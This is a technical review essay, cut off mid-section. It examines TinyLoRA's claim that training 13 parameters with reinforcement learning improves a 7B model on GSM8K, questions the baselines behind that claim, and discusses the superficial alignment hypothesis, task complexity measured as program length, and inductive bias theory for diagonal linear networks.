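RoBERTa-Large needed 207 trained numbers to learn to match sentences, and those numbers moved its weights in random directions. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used far fewer on a harder task by choosing the directions more carefully and training with reinforcement learning. They report that training 13 numbers raised the score of a model with 7.6 billion weights from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Their method works as described, but the size of the gain is doubtful because others measure about 91% for the same model before this training.

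### From thousands of numbers per matrix to a shared one

The singular value decomposition splits any weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces. Each piece measures how far the input points along one direction, multiplies that by a strength, and adds that much of an output direction. Morris and colleagues keep the two strongest pieces of each matrix W and freeze them. The columns of V hold the two input directions, the diagonal of Σ holds the two strengths, and the columns of U hold the two output directions.

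An earlier method, LoRA-XS, trains a small matrix R between the frozen parts:

W' = W + UΣRVᵀ

With two pieces, R is 2 × 2. A 4096 × 4096 matrix then has four trainable numbers, where an ordinary rank-2 adapter has 16,384. TinyLoRA goes further by building R from fixed random 2 × 2 matrices P₁ to P_u and training only their coefficients:

W' = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

As with ordinary LoRA, the search begins at the unchanged model.

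Suppose there is one coefficient v, the two strengths are 10 and 6, and an input points 2 along the first input direction and 1 along the second. The frozen matrix adds 20 and 6 along the two output directions. If P has rows (0.5, −1.2) and (0.8, 0.3), it turns (2, 1) into (−0.2, 1.9), and multiplying by the strengths gives (−2, 11.4). At v = 0.01, one hundredth of this is added to the outputs, which become 19.98 and 6.114. Training v can enlarge or reverse the change but can't alter the ratio between its two parts, because P is fixed before training.

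The last step is to let several matrices share the same v. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the main model in the experiments, has 196 adapted matrices, seven in each of its 28 layers. A run with 196 trained numbers uses one number per matrix. In a run with 13, twelve of the numbers are each shared by 16 matrices, and the last is shared by the remaining four. Each matrix still has its own random P. Sharing among matrices at similar depth worked better than sharing among matrices of the same type. Keeping more than two pieces of each matrix made the results worse, perhaps because the extra frozen directions made v harder to train.

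### How many models 208 bits can describe

Thirteen numbers of 16 bits each take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes. With the starting model and the random matrices fixed, training can produce at most 2²⁰⁸ different models, about 4 × 10⁶². Full finetuning of the same model in the same format sets about 122 billion bits. Spread over the 7,500 training problems, 208 bits come to 0.03 bits per problem, so the adapter can't have memorised the answers.

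The count also limits how misleading the training score can be, by the same compression argument that Aghajanyan and colleagues used, but here without an unknown constant. For a set of N models fixed in advance and m independent training problems, a standard result states that with 95% probability every model in the set satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((ln N + ln 20) / 2m)

With N = 2²⁰⁸ and m = 7,500, the last term is about 0.10, so the true accuracy on problems of the same kind is at most about ten points below the training accuracy. With 196 trained numbers, the term rises to 0.38. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adopts TinyLoRA to get a search space small enough for an informative bound. The calculation assumes that the starting model is independent of the training problems, which is false if pretraining included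 them.

### Two baselines, both doubtful

In the main experiment, the model made three passes through the GSM8K problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if its answer matched the correct one exactly and 0 otherwise. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates for each adapter size and kept the best. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 76% to 91% with 13 trained numbers and to 95% with 120. Training a single number raised it by about four percentage points. Supervised finetuning on the dataset's answers reached 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120, and it worked best with at least a million numbers.

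The 76% is hard to reconcile with other measurements of the model before this experiment. The developers' *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 91.6%. In *How Low Can You Go* (2026), Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues ran TinyLoRA on ten models, including this one. Before training it, they measured 91.7% under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and 90.9% when sampling tokens according to their probabilities.

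Morris and colleagues don't explain the difference. A score on this benchmark depends on the prompt, the length limit and the form in which the checker accepts an answer, and training can correct a mismatch with any of these. Formatting accounted for about 60% of Gan and Isola's gain with a smaller Qwen model. The TinyLoRA experiments also give inconsistent untrained scores for the 3-billion-weight model. One table lists 76.0%, but the score must be below 60% in another experiment, where reaching 70% is described as a gain of more than ten points. A large part of the 15-point gain therefore probably comes from adapting to the test set-up. The 95% score with 120 trained numbers is still about three points above the best untrained measurement, so some of the improvement may be real.

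When Kulkarni and colleagues trained 1 to 16 numbers with GRPO, sampled accuracy on GSM8K rose by at most 0.4 points. However, they trained on competition problems instead of GSM8K, so this isn't an exact repeat.

A second set of results starts from a different baseline. Here Morris and colleagues trained on harder problems and averaged the scores on six benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva Math, OlympiadBench and two American competitions, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. Their table starts the 7-billion-weight model at 88.2% on GSM8K, and its caption credits the untrained and fully finetuned rows to earlier work by Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*. In that work, both rows belong to the base model Qwen2.5-7B, which had not been finetuned to follow instructions. The table below adds the scores that Kulkarni and colleagues measured for the untrained Instruct model, in percent:

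| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model (Zeng and colleagues) | 88.2 | 64.6 | 40.3 |
| 13 trained numbers | 91.8 | 74.6 | 50.1 |
| 196 trained numbers | 92.2 | 76.6 | 53.2 |
| Full finetuning of the base model (Zeng and colleagues) | 91.7 | 78.2 | 55.2 |
| Untrained Instruct model, greedy (Kulkarni and colleagues) | 91.7 | 75.4 | 51.4 |
| Untrained Instruct model, sampled (Kulkarni and colleagues) | 90.9 | 72.1 | 48.4 |

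Morris and colleagues conclude that training 196 numbers keeps 87% of the gain from full finetuning, or (53.2 − 40.3) / (55.2 − 40.3). If the trained rows started from the Instruct model, this fraction compares two different models. Relative to the last two rows, training 13 numbers changed the average by −1.3 to +1.7 points, and training 196 numbers raised it by 1.8 to 4.8 points. These ranges are rough because the test conditions differed.

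Perhaps the label is wrong and the trained rows also started from the base model, in which case the gain would stand. But when Kulkarni and colleagues trained 16 numbers on the base model, its average score with greedy decoding rose only from about 40.6 to 43.7. They shared every number across the whole network, which is probably less effective, but 50.1 still looks much more like an Instruct model's score.

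### Why a reward might need fewer numbers than an example

Whatever the true baseline, reinforcement learning did better than supervised finetuning at the same size. Morris and colleagues explain this by how much information each training signal carries. In supervised finetuning, the model has to predict every token in a given solution. A token that the model gave probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so a solution of 100 tokens, each with probability ½, carries 100 bits. Most of those bits concern wording and layout, and the example doesn't mark which ones matter for getting the answer right.

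In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text itself, so the only new information is the score. Four attempts, each scored 0 or 1, provide at most four bits. The scores also separate useful features from useless ones. If answers that begin with "Let's" are right as often as other answers, the updates for and against that opening cancel over many attempts. Updates in favour of writing out each step accumulate if doing so makes answers right more often. Morris and colleagues infer that supervised finetuning needs room for many irrelevant details, while reinforcement learning doesn't. The review *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) reports a similar argument for why ordinary LoRA of minimal rank can match full finetuning in reinforcement learning.

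The argument about separation is more convincing than the bit count, which doesn't explain the result on its own. Over three passes, the GSM8K run produced 90,000 scored attempts, so the rewards could have carried up to 90,000 bits, more than 400 times the adapter's capacity of 208 bits. Neither method can store its training signal in that space. With only 13 numbers to adjust, supervised finetuning has to use them for whatever lowers the loss most, which may be matching the wording of the solutions, while reinforcement learning uses them for whatever raises the number of correct answers. On this reading, the results differ because the two objectives reward different things, and a tight restriction makes the difference visible because the model can't satisfy both aims at once.

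The experiment also changed two things at once. The supervised runs used text from another source and no scores, while the reinforcement learning runs used scores and the model's own text. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that training on the model's own outputs might behave differently. A cleaner test would be to finetune the same 13 numbers on the model's own correct answers and see whether the gap remains. If it closed, the source of the text would explain the result better than the reward.

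The interpretation of supervised finetuning also depends on the doubtful baseline. If the baseline is 76%, supervised finetuning with 13 numbers gained seven points, nearly half as much as reinforcement learning, which suggests that the adapter was too small for the task. If the baseline is 91%, supervised finetuning made the model worse, which suggests that the example solutions taught it a poorer way of answering.

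### What so few numbers can change

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge needed to solve the problems and that training only changes the style of its answers, for instance by making them longer. The first claim is hard to dispute, since 26 bytes can't hold the rules of arithmetic. The second is less certain, because a small change could also make the model use a better method that it rarely used before.

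The base model shows the effect of training more clearly because it has more room to improve. Kulkarni and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K with both sampling and greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. With sampling, the model started at 64.9%, and GRPO raised that by 6.9 points with 4 trained numbers, 12.7 with 16 and 15.6 with 256. With greedy decoding, it started at 88.0% and stayed within about 1.3 points of that however many numbers were trained. So training mostly made the sampled answers more like the model's original greedy answers. That is useful when a system samples its answers, but it adds little to what the model could already do.

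The pattern is weaker on the harder MATH-500 problems. Before training, sampled accuracy was 43.5% and greedy accuracy was 64.0%. Training 256 numbers raised sampled accuracy to 60.4%, still below the untrained model's greedy accuracy. Training a LoRA adapter with 81 million parameters raised sampled accuracy to 72.0%, which exceeds it. Whether long reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities is a separate dispute.

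A search that directly scored greedy answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 41.5% to 68.8% on GSM8K by training only two numbers. Before this training, many of the model's answers ended in a loop, repeating the same text, and part of the improvement came from stopping that.

For that search, Kulkarni and colleagues replaced gradient training with Bayesian optimisation, the guided search that Cendra and colleagues used. With up to four trained numbers, it matched or beat GRPO on most models. On Qwen2.5-7B with two numbers, it raised sampled MATH-500 accuracy by 7.1 points, compared with 2.2 for GRPO. Gradient training had therefore missed better settings even when there were only two numbers to set.

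GRPO did better than Bayesian optimisation when there was no improvement to find, reversing the earlier order. On the Instruct model with four numbers, Bayesian optimisation lowered sampled MATH-500 accuracy by 1.0 point, while GRPO raised it by 0.2. This is because their inductive biases differ. GRPO starts each number at zero. Over 400 steps, a consistent gradient moves a number about 400 learning rates, but a purely noisy gradient typically moves it only √400 = 20, because the steps mostly cancel. Bayesian optimisation has no such preference for staying near the starting point. It returns the candidate with the best score, and when all candidates are equally good, chance determines which one that is.

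### Why Qwen responds more than Llama

The method is much less effective on Llama, Meta's family of models. Morris and colleagues estimate that Llama needs about ten times as many trained numbers to match Qwen's performance. Llama hardly improved with fewer than five. With 100, the 3-billion-weight Llama model reached 60% on GSM8K, while the Qwen model of the same size reached 74%.

Part of the gap probably comes from habits the models had before finetuning. Zeng and colleagues counted how often base models checked their work, backtracked or tried cases one by one on competition problems. Qwen2.5-7B did these things from the start and changed little during reinforcement learning. In Llama 3.1 8B, checking and trying cases were rare at first and became three to four times as common. Zeng and colleagues attribute Qwen's existing habits to the large amount of synthetic data in its pretraining.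 Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had also been finetuned before TinyLoRA trained the 13 numbers. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, that finetuning included preference training on about 150,000 pairs, in areas that included mathematics, and then reinforcement learning with GRPO, the same algorithm that TinyLoRA uses.

Another part of the gap is a lack of training signal. When Kulkarni and colleagues gave the Llama 3.1 8B base model hard problems, it solved 3% of them. In 90% of its groups of four attempts, all four got the same score, so those groups gave it nothing to learn from. TinyLoRA with up to four numbers changed the scores of this model, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B by less than two points. But full finetuning by Zeng and colleagues, who stress that problems must match a model's ability, raised the same Llama base model's score on GSM8K from 39.7% to 79.2%. Llama's failure to improve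 with a tiny adapter on hard problems therefore doesn't show how many trained numbers it needs.

Another possible explanation, which Morris and colleagues raise, is that Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems, or even the test problems. Training might then only make memorized solutions easier to produce. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, Qwen's developers removed a training text if it shared with a test item a sequence of tokens, in the same order but not necessarily adjacent, that was at least 13 tokens long and made up at least 60% of the shorter text. This filter catches close copies but could miss reworded or translated problems. Testing the adapters on problems written after the model's release would help determine whether memorization explains the result.

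Across the Qwen2.5 Instruct models, Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer trained numbers to reach 95% of their fully finetuned performance, and that the smallest updates helped only the larger models. For the 3-billion-weight model, training 16 numbers raised the six-benchmark average from 32.7 to 37.1, and training 252 raised it to 45.0, compared with 48.0 for full finetuning. They expect that a handful of numbers may be enough to train models with trillions of weights for many tasks. Aghajanyan and colleagues found a similar trend for intrinsic dimension. However, larger models also tend to start closer to the maximum score on these benchmarks, which makes 95% of the final score easier to reach.

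All of these results concern mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and Morris and colleagues caution that they may not carry over to science or creative writing. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) applies TinyLoRA outside mathematics, with a more modest aim. It trains between a handful and a few hundred numbers to change how high a robot, controlled by a 7-billion-weight model, holds an object while carrying it. The model had already been trained on all 130 tasks in the benchmark, so the adapter only has to adjust how it performs them.

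## Measuring an adaptation in bytes

The 13 trained numbers in Morris and colleagues' adapter fit into 26 bytes. Developers also adapt models with a thousand example answers or a page of instructions. We can compare these with an adapter by counting bytes, but not by counting trained numbers. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, by Vergara-Browne and colleagues, counts bytes to test an older claim that finetuning adds very little to what a model learned in pretraining.

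### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the claim in *LIMA*. They hypothesized that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that finetuning only teaches it which format to use when it answers people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough. They finetuned a 65-billion-weight LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens, mostly from online forums and how-to articles. Crowd workers then compared its answers to 300 new prompts with those of leading products of the time. The workers judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning from human preferences, in 65%.

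People who compare two answers may mostly be judging style. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, finetuned one copy of the Llama 3 8B base model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the GSM8K copy solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's instructions for judges, it preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K copy's 0.24% of the time. A preference test therefore can't show whether 1,000 examples are enough for a task with right and wrong answers.

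On such tasks, accuracy kept rising with more examples. Raghavendra and colleagues fitted it with a power law:

accuracy ≈ a · D^(1/b)

Here D is the number of examples. For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66, which gives an accuracy of about 36% at 100 examples, 48% at 1,000 and 62% at 7,500. Every tenfold increase in examples multiplies accuracy by 1.35. The curve has to flatten eventually, since it would otherwise pass 100% at about 280,000 examples. For code the gain was much smaller, about 10% per tenfold increase.

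GPT-4o also sorted the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting mistakes levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, while reasoning mistakes kept falling. The continued fall is evidence against the hypothesis, but it isn't decisive, because the finetuned model may have learned to use an existing ability more reliably.

A test with new facts gives stronger evidence that finetuning can add knowledge. The group collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when the model's pretraining data ended, and finetuned the base model on a direct question about each. Accuracy on those questions rose from 8% to 65% through memorisation. But accuracy also rose from 12% to 37% on questions that needed a further step, such as naming the father of the year's most-streamed singer. It reached 55% on these when the model had learned to reason in steps before it was finetuned on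 the events. Still, a hundred facts are very few compared with what pretraining provides.

Lambert (2025), drawing on experience with building models, agrees in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the base model sets most of the final model's potential, and compares the base model to the chassis of a racing car, which a team improves on all season. But reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can teach a base model to write out long chains of reasoning. Its scores then rise on other reasoning tests too, which is hard to call a change of style. Finetuning also takes a growing share of the computation. For DeepSeek-R1, reinforcement learning used 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of what pretraining took, and developers have since scaled it up. Lambert expects the view that finetuning merely brings out existing abilities to hold only for lighter finetuning.

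An earlier essay, Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, is more favourable to that view. It notes that supervised finetuning on up to 14.3 million mathematics examples kept improving a model, but most of the gain came early, and reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems did better.

### Task complexity

Much of this dispute turns on words like "knowledge" and "abilities", which the hypothesis leaves undefined. Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace them with the length of a program. A task T consists of possible inputs and outputs, a probability distribution p over the inputs, and a scoring function S. In grade-school mathematics, an input might ask how many fruits three apples and two oranges make. S is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The score of a program P is its average over problems drawn from p:

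score(P) = E[S(x, P(x))]

Task complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a score of δ:

C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

C(T_90%) is thus the length of the shortest program that solves 90% of the problems from scratch. Such a program would have to contain whatever it needs to understand English and plan a calculation, so it is presumably very long. C(T_δ | θ) is the same minimum when the program may also use the model's weights θ, which don't count towards its length. The difference is the information that the model holds about the task:

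I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

If the shortest program had a billion bits without the model and a million with it, the model would hold 999 million bits of information about the task. This quantity can't be negative, because a program can ignore the weights. It also can't exceed the compressed size of the weights by more than a small constant, because a program written without the model could include the compressed weights. Olmo3 7B's weights take up about 14 gigabytes, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues shrank them by about a fifth with an ordinary zip file.

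The hypothesis is now that many useful tasks have a high C(T_δ) but a low C(T_δ | θ). There is no natural cutoff for "low", so the group reports how the score rises with program length. Unlike Zhou and colleagues' claim, this version doesn't mention format, so a short program counts as superficial even if it makes the model reason differently.

No algorithm can compute these minimum lengths in general. Any working program gives an upper limit on C(T_δ | θ), since the shortest one can't be longer. No comparable method gives a useful lower limit on C(T_δ), so the claim that school mathematics is complex without a model remains an assumption. The closest thing to evidence is a test in which Olmo3 7B started from random weights. With the same methods and programs of any length, it never scored above 1.1% on GSM8K, compared with 67.6% from pretrained weights.

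### Three ways to write a short program

Each program is a Python script with a data file, and its length is the combined size of the two. The scripts take up roughly 2,000 to 8,400 bits.

One kind of program carries training examples and finetunes the model on them when it runs. The model compresses the examples by arithmetic coding, which gives likely tokens short codes. A token with probability ½ takes one bit, whereas writing out its number in SmolLM3's vocabulary of 128,000 would take 17. The model trains on each batch after compressing it, so later batches tend to need fewer bits. The finished program decompresses a batch, trains the model on it, and uses the updated model to decompress the next. The group tried sets of 8 to 32,768 examples, as well as the full dataset.

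Other programs contain a trained low-rank adapter, stored at 16 bits per trained number, so a rank-1 adapter for a 4096 × 4096 matrix takes up 16 kilobytes. A variant called Bayesian-LoRA also learns the rank and numerical precision to use for each matrix. For mathematics, these adapters were trained on 395,000 examples, none of which count towards the program's length.

The remaining programs leave the weights unchanged and put a compressed prompt before each question. The prompt contains a few solved examples and sometimes an explanation of the task.

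The experiments used pretrained checkpoints of SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B on GSM8K, English-to-French translation and IFEval, which tests whether answers obey rules such as using only lowercase letters. BLEU, the translation score, measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Pretrained model and task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3 32B, mathematics | 545 bytes | 72.2% |
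| Olmo3 32B, mathematics | 151 kilobytes | 78.4% |
| Olmo3 7B, mathematics | 625 kilobytes | 67.6% |
| SmolLM3 3B, mathematics | 6.2 gigabytes | 58.4% |
| Olmo3 7B, translation | 499 bytes | 34.43 BLEU |
| Olmo3 7B, instruction following | 3.1 megabytes | 68.5% |

Without adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems, and Olmo3 7B scored 22.63 BLEU on translation. The script for a prompt program takes 3,704 bits, or 463 bytes. If the 545-byte program in the first row of the table is a prompt program, as the shortest ones generally were, its compressed prompt takes up only about 82 bytes. Much of this program's gain probably comes from showing the model what an answer should look like, since the starting scores used a minimal prompt and adaptation corrects formatting mistakes first. Going from 545 bytes to 151 kilobytes, about the size of one ImageNet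 photograph, added only 6.2 points.

Prompts gave the best results at the shortest lengths, compressed examples at middle lengths, and adapters at the longest. This order may depend on which adapters the group tried, since none was as small as the 13-number adapter.

### How loose the upper limits are

SmolLM3 has about 3 billion weights, which take up about 6 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The 6.2-gigabyte program therefore almost certainly contains a complete set of finetuned weights, so it would work without the pretrained model. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the compressed size of the whole mathematics dataset at about 3 × 10⁷ bits, less than 4 megabytes. A program containing this dataset could repeat the training run and arrive at the same weights, as long as the computation is exactly reproducible, so reaching the same performance probably takes megabytes at most. They use the same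 reasoning against methods that store a finetuning update at one bit per weight, but don't apply it to their own 6.2-gigabyte figure. Their full-dataset program must have scored lower than the 6.2-gigabyte one, perhaps because they tried it with a different range of learning rates.

The adapter lengths are also too high. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained adapters to memorise sequences of random tokens. Pretraining doesn't help to predict such tokens, so any improvement over chance measures what the adapter has stored. On a small model, adapters held 2 to 3.4 bits per trained number, far below the 16 counted in the program length. Adapters also use some of that capacity to store details that don't help with the task. At equal accuracy on three-digit addition, supervised finetuning stored about three times as much information about its training examples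 as GRPO, which supports Morris and colleagues' explanation of why reinforcement learning needs fewer trained numbers.

David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, compressed finished adapters as far as they could while keeping 90% of the improvement in loss on new examples. For mathematics on Qwen2.5-7B, the adapter needed only 0.41 bits per number, about a fortieth of the uncompressed 16. An adapter trained on the same data for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised in mathematics, needed 1.03 bits. The data alone therefore don't determine the length of an adaptation. The higher figure doesn't mean that the specialised model knew less, because the target was a share of whatever improvement was left to make.

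Compression sometimes improved the result. In one experiment, David and colleagues trained an adapter on mathematics problems with correct final answers but explanations taken from other problems. This lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 77.6% to 23.7%. Heavily compressing the same adapter raised it to 82.9%, above the original score. Much of the recovery came from making the update smaller, and the update's strongest directions had done most of the harm. The shortest program for a task may therefore behave quite differently from the trained model it came from.

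### What finetuning does to the length

With the developers' fully finetuned versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo3 7B, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes brought little further gain on mathematics or instruction following. These versions also scored higher than the pretrained ones. SmolLM3, for example, reached 82.8% on GSM8K, compared with 58.4% for its pretrained version. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes high scores reachable and that finetuning shortens the program needed to reach them.

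However, the developers had included training data for GSM8K and IFEval in the finetuning of both models, so the weights already contained information that a program would otherwise have to carry. The comparison also seems to cover more than finetuning. The pretrained checkpoints come from the end of the first training stage, and SmolLM3 then trained on another 3.2 trillion tokens before its finetuning began. Some of the shortening may be due to this additional training.

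These results don't refute the critics, because Raghavendra and colleagues counted the examples that training needs, while Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured the length of the resulting program. These two quantities can change independently, since a 13-number adapter is the same size whether it trains on a hundred problems or a million. A power law in the number of examples is compatible with a short program that takes many examples to find.

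Vergara-Browne and colleagues instead reply that their definition includes the score δ. A task may need little information to reach 78% and much more to reach 95%. This makes both sides' findings consistent, but it weakens the hypothesis, which is now only that a short program is enough for a good score, with "good" left unspecified.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, instead defined superficial knowledge by location, as only what a model gains when training changes its output layer, the last matrix, which produces the token scores. Changing that layer wasn't enough for GSM8K, so they concluded that finetuning for reasoning is more than superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that training only the output layer of Olmo3 7B gave programs that were neither short nor accurate, and they see no reason to restrict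 "superficial" to one layer. Both findings can be right, since a small adapter can change every layer.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) examines whether finetuning raises the probability of behaviours the model could already produce or extends the range of behaviours it can produce. Supervised and reinforcement learning finetuning might each do either. Program length doesn't show which has happened, because a few bytes might be enough for both.

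### Short programs that are hard to find

The length excludes Python libraries, including the code that runs the language model. In theory, switching to another programming language changes every length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be as large as a whole library, far more than 545 bytes. The shortest lengths are therefore useful for comparing programs written under the same rules, but mean little as absolute amounts.

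A more serious omission is that a program's length doesn't measure how hard the program is to find. Suppose a model's weights contained the answers to an exam, encrypted with a 128-bit key. A program containing the key would be very short, but someone without the key who tried a billion keys per second would need about 5 × 10²¹ years on average to find it. Gradient descent wouldn't help, because with a good cipher, a key with 127 correct bits works no better than a random one. The 545-byte program for Olmo3 32B is much longer than the key, but finding it probably took little more than trying a few example problems. How easily a search succeeds depends on things other than length, such as how common good solutions are when guessing at random, or whether there is a useful slope to follow when using gradient descent.

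In *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Liu and Pass (2020) linked the problem of finding shortest programs to cryptography. Secure encryption depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist exactly when no efficient algorithm can reliably compute the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a time limit. So if encryption can be secure, no efficient general method can find these shortest programs. The theorem concerns arbitrary strings, so it doesn't show that any particular finetuning task is hard.

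Task complexity also ignores how long a program runs. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) criticise older measures of information for assuming unlimited computation. Their example is AlphaZero, which learned to play board games better than any human by playing against itself. The rules and the learning algorithm are short, but the trained network is large and took a lot of computation to produce. By the definition of C(T_δ), chess is a simple task, because a short program could search every possible game to the end. By this measure, no trained model can hold much information about chess, however much computation it saves. Finzi and colleagues propose measuring the structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data. School mathematics in English is probably less affected, since a program can't work out English by computation alone.

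This matters when judging whether it is safe to publish a model's weights, a use that Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest for the measure. If I(T_δ; θ) is low for a dangerous task, they reason, publishing the weights doesn't make the task easier. But as with chess, the measure could be low and the model could still save an attacker years of computation. The need for a long search also protects only temporarily, because once someone has found a 151-kilobyte program, anyone with the weights can copy it.

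## A small network in which the bias can be calculated

The length of a program shows how much information an adaptation needs, but not which of the many models that fit the data will result from training. Nobody can calculate that for a language model, but an exact formula exists for a much simpler model, the diagonal linear network. *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (Lippl and Lindsey, 2023) used this network to show that finetuning can favour solutions that rely on only a few of the features learned in pretraining. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) then showed when this happens.

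### One path for each feature

In a diagonal linear network, each input feature x_d has its own path to the output. A hidden weight w_d multiplies the feature, an output weight v_d multiplies the result, and the network adds up all the paths:

y = Σ v_d w_d x_d

The product β_d = v_d w_d is the feature's coefficient, so the network computes the same function as a linear model. But it learns differently, because gradient descent changes the two factors instead of their product. The slope of the loss with respect to v_d is proportional to w_d, so a feature's coefficient changes faster when its hidden weight is large. Each feature also has a second path whose output the network subtracts, so its coefficient can start at zero even when none of its weights is zero.

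With very small training steps, we can solve the equations of training exactly. Let a_d be the total push that training has given to β_d, that is, the learning rate times the downhill slope, summed over all steps. If the two paths of each feature start out equal, then

β_d = s_d · sinh(2a_d)

where s_d is the starting value of w_d² + v_d², and sinh(t) is (eᵗ − e⁻ᵗ)/2. In an ordinary linear model that starts at zero, β_d would simply equal a_d. The sinh curve is almost straight near zero and exponential further out. If 2a_d is 0.2, doubling the push roughly doubles the coefficient. If it is 2, doubling the push makes the coefficient 7.5 times as large.

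The two parts of this curve correspond to the lazy and rich regimes. When s_d is large compared with the coefficient the data require, training stays on the straight part, the hidden weights barely change, and the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. When s_d is small, the hidden and output weights have to grow together, and the features that the gradient pushes hardest outgrow the rest. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, showed that the scale of the initial weights controls the transition. Training from large weights ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squares Σβ_d² (the ℓ2 penalty), while training from very small weights ends at the one with the smallest sum of absolute values Σ|β_d| (the ℓ1 penalty), which tends to be sparse, with most coefficients zero. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization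 Shape* (2021), by Azulay and colleagues, showed that the balance between the layers also matters.

### Selecting among pretrained features

Lippl and Lindsey started pretraining from almost zero weights. Pretraining then leaves both weights of a used feature d with a size of about √|β_PT,d|, where β_PT,d is the feature's pretrained coefficient. Before finetuning, they reset every output weight to a constant γ, so s_d becomes |β_PT,d| + γ². Features that pretraining used strongly therefore start finetuning with a large s_d, and unused features start with a small one, about γ².

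If the new task needs only a small coefficient on a strong pretrained feature, the penalty for using that feature is close to β²/|β_PT|. Finetuning then favours strong pretrained features but spreads the solution across many of them. For a feature that pretraining didn't use, the penalty is roughly proportional to |β|, which favours learning only a few new features. Between these extremes, finetuning favours solutions that use only a few of the pretrained features, which Lippl and Lindsey call nested feature selection.

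Experiments tested this on artificial tasks with 1,000 input features. The pretraining task depended on 40 of them and the finetuning task on a subset of those 40. An ideal learner would need fewer examples for a smaller subset, but ordinary finetuning barely benefited from a smaller subset. Multiplying the weights by a factor below 1 before finetuning made it benefit. Halving the hidden weights, for example, cuts s_d to a quarter, which moves training further up the curve.

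Small networks with ReLU units benefited from small subsets even without this rescaling. In these networks, finetuning can also slightly change a feature's direction, which makes the penalty more like ℓ1. Lippl and Lindsey say they saw this result before they derived the explanation, so it's weaker evidence for the theory than a successful prediction would be.

### The penalty

Anguita and colleagues allow any starting weights before pretraining and describe them with two numbers, the overall scale c = w² + v² and the balance between the layers λ = (w² − v²)/c. The balance ranges from −1, when the hidden weights are zero, to 1, when the output weights are zero. After pretraining, they reset the output weights to γ and make each feature's two paths equal, so the network outputs zero when finetuning begins.

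Their Theorem 4.1 states that finetuning ends at the solution that fits the new data with the smallest penalty Q_k(β) = Σ q(β_d), where

q(β_d) = (√k_d/4) · [1 − √(1 + ζ²) + ζ · arcsinh(ζ)], with ζ = 2β_d/√k_d

√k_d = 2c(1 + λ) · [1 + √(1 + (β_PT,d/c)²)] + 2γ²

Here arcsinh is the inverse of sinh. The last term in the printed theorem is γ², but the derivation in the appendix gives 2γ², which matches Lippl and Lindsey's formula.

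Features that pretraining used strongly have a large k_d, which lowers the penalty for using them. When c is tiny and γ is zero, √k_d is about 2(1 + λ)|β_PT,d|, so a feature with four times the pretrained strength has four times the √k_d. The penalty for a small coefficient is about β²/(2√k_d), so it is a quarter as large for that feature. For large coefficients, the penalty is nearly proportional to |β| and depends much less on the pretrained strength.

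The penalty describes where plain gradient descent stops, even though it isn't added to the loss. As in an ordinary linear model, the total pushes a_d form a weighted sum of the training inputs. At a minimum of Q_k subject to fitting the data, the slopes of the penalty must also form such a sum. The slope of q is ½arcsinh(2β_d/√k_d), which equals a_d because √k_d = 2s_d.

### Two features and one training example

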